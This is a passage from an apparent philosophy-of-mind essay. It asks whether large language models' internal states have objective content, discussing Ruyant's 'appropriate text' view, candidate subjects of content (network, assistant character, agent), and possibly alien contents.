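Even so, history rules out most candidates. The 1,000 answers would not support the claim that the state represents the price of copper, for example. So a state's content can objectively lie within a certain range, even if only an interpreter's interests pick out one content within it. Varied training narrows the range, because properties that occur together in one task often occur separately in another.

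### Ruyant's map of appropriate text

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a conclusion much closer to the second row of the table. He treats a language model as a model in the scientist's sense, something people use to learn about something else, as they use a map to learn about a city. Someone who tries to navigate Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, which still represents Lisbon. So the user's intentions can't determine what a map represents. Ruyant thinks norms of appropriate use determine it, and that makers can establish those norms.

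The makers of a language model shape what counts as appropriate text at several stages. They leave out texts that contain blacklisted words, judge the quality of other texts by their similarity to trusted sources such as Wikipedia, and later train the model on people's ratings. Ruyant concludes that each model represents a class of appropriate text, constructed by its makers for their purposes. On this view, when a model continues "Venus is a" with "planet", the output stands for an English word, not a kind of astronomical object. Talking to a chatbot is therefore a sort of fiction, in which the user imagines a conversation and the model helps to work out how it would go under the makers' norms. The fiction can become real when someone sends an email that the model drafted, just as an engineer's imagined bridge can become real.

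Ruyant gives three reasons for thinking that language models don't represent the world directly. The first is that some tokens stand for nothing in the world, such as the pieces "und", "es" and "ired" that make up "undesired" in some models. This reason is fairly weak, because single letters usually stand for nothing either, yet written sentences are about things. The second is that the training data consists of texts. This is a serious reason when applied to pre-training, but Ruyant extends it to AlphaGo, which he regards as a model of Go games and not as an agent that plays Go. That view is hard to accept, because AlphaGo's training rewarded it for winning. The third is that the makers call their products models of language, which is weak because a name is poor evidence of what something does.

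Ruyant also infers that a chatbot's fabrications aren't a defect, because its makers didn't design it to be accurate about the world. Yet he says that factual constraints are part of what makes a text appropriate. If the makers count "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as inappropriate because it is false, then a model that outputs it has misrepresented the class of appropriate texts because of a fact about Australia. Although the makers chose the norm, they don't control which sentences meet it.

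His view doesn't exclude a selected-effects account of the states inside a model, because something can be an instrument for people and also have states with their own contents. For example, miners used canaries to detect gas. A canary falling off its perch meant danger to the miners, even though the canary's own states were about seeds and perches.

### Whether content needs a subject

According to the fourth step of the argument, a language model needs nothing, unlike a canary, which needs seeds. One might conclude that the model's states have no content, on the view that success has to be success *for* somebody and that a fall in the loss isn't good or bad for the network.

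*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* sets a related condition on the kind of representation it discusses. An error must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgement. A frog that swallows dirt stays hungry and keeps hunting. A chatbot that gives the wrong birthday carries on as before unless the user complains. A coding agent whose program fails a test detects the failure and tries something else.

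The condition is more reasonable if it requires only that errors of the same general kind have sometimes made a difference to the system. Requiring every error to do so would be too strong, because a man can die falsely believing that his father was a war hero without anything ever going wrong as a result. Trained models meet the weaker condition because errors in training changed their weights, although the process that made the changes was outside the network.

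Something can also have content without having needs of its own. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss the edge detectors in the brain's first visual area. These cells respond to the Kanizsa triangle, an illusion in which people see the sides of a triangle that nobody has drawn, and so misrepresent an edge as being there. Edge detectors have no needs, but they belong to an animal that has them, so the example leaves open whether there could be content if nothing had needs.

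A viewpoint doesn't require a subject. Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to whichever player moves next, and the network is neither player.

So the fourth step is defensible for a model that only predicts text, but only someone who accepts standards of success without an owner will conclude that the content is objective. Someone who thinks content requires needs will say the model has no content, and someone who counts low loss as the model's own end will say it has content relative to that end, much like the frog.

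### Network, character or agent

If content does need a subject, it isn't obvious which part of a chatbot is the subject. One candidate is the network, since selection acted on its weights and its states are therefore the most likely to have functions. But other software picks each token, as Ruyant points out, and the network has no fixed character. Without a prompt, it will usually continue "I am" as a human would.

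Another candidate is the assistant, the helpful character that post-training and the prompt set up. Suppose a user asks for a story about a doctor who mistakes shingles for eczema. The doctor believes that the patient has eczema, but the network probably needs a state that registers shingles to describe the mistake well. The content of the doctor's belief, like that of Dr Watson's beliefs, comes from the story and its readers, whereas the network's state could have content even if nobody read the story. Usually the character is the assistant itself, and post-training has favoured an assistant that gets things right, so the character's beliefs are harder to distinguish from the network's states. They still differ whenever the assistant says something that the network has the information to correct.

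A third candidate is the whole agent, including its tools and memory. Suppose an agent writes "dentist, Friday, 4 pm" in a file and reads it the next day before booking a taxi. If the note is wrong, the taxi comes at the wrong time. The company could replace the network overnight and the new one could use the same note, so the note's content can't belong to the network alone. The whole agent is also the candidate that most plausibly has aims. On Butlin's account, as Millière and Buckner describe it, a system is an agent if it learns to choose outputs for their value in reaching a goal over several steps, which many such systems arguably do. Having desires requires more, including an integrated set of goals acquired through learning, but most of these systems get their goals from designers.

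The choice of candidate affects how one should attribute contents. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, summarise Shea's argument that an agent's representations must be coherent in some sense, and that a mechanism must keep them coherent. Anyone who attributes a representation to an agent must therefore consider its other representations. A network that writes the lines of both the doctor and a colleague who spots the mistake needn't be coherent in this way, because nobody has to regard it as a single agent with a single view of the patient.

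The contents may not all be relative to one subject. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Fintan Mallory argues that no one kind of component, such as single neurons or patterns of activation, carries all of a language model's representations. This fits teleosemantics, because selection can preserve any part that makes a difference. The network's state about shingles and the agent's note about the dentist can each have a content and a history, even if the two don't belong to the same subject.

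### Contents that match no human concept

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents may be "alien", which also bears on objectivity. If a state represented something no person had a concept of, no reader could have supplied its content.

Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" are a mild example of unfamiliar content. Researchers first looked for black and white, but anyone can understand "mine" and "yours" once someone has thought of them. Truly alien content would be a condition that people could describe only at great length, or not at all. An unfamiliar format doesn't imply unfamiliar content. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Colin Klein argues that language models can represent complex structures even though their internal formats are remarkably simple compared with ours.

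Allowing alien contents risks leaving nothing that counts as an error. Suppose a state that seems to track true claims about history also occurs for some invented claims. One could call these cases mistakes, or say that the state correctly represents an alien property that the invented claims share with the true ones. Someone could reinterpret any error in any system this way, which is the disjunction problem again. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves want a theory of content for networks to explain error, distinguish content from mere correlation and help predict what happens when researchers change a state.

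We should therefore accept an alien content only if it explains why training kept the state and predicts untested cases. For example, a state that represents claims that would pass a judge's quick check should occur for a newly invented claim about an obscure battle, but not for one about Waterloo. A state that tracked the truth would ideally occur for neither. If a state followed the first pattern over many examples, and the training records showed that judges had checked only claims about famous battles, the alien reading would be better. The state would then have been accurate when it occurred for the false claim about the obscure battle, because that claim would pass a quick check. The developer would have to look elsewhere in the network for a state that represents what happened in the battle.
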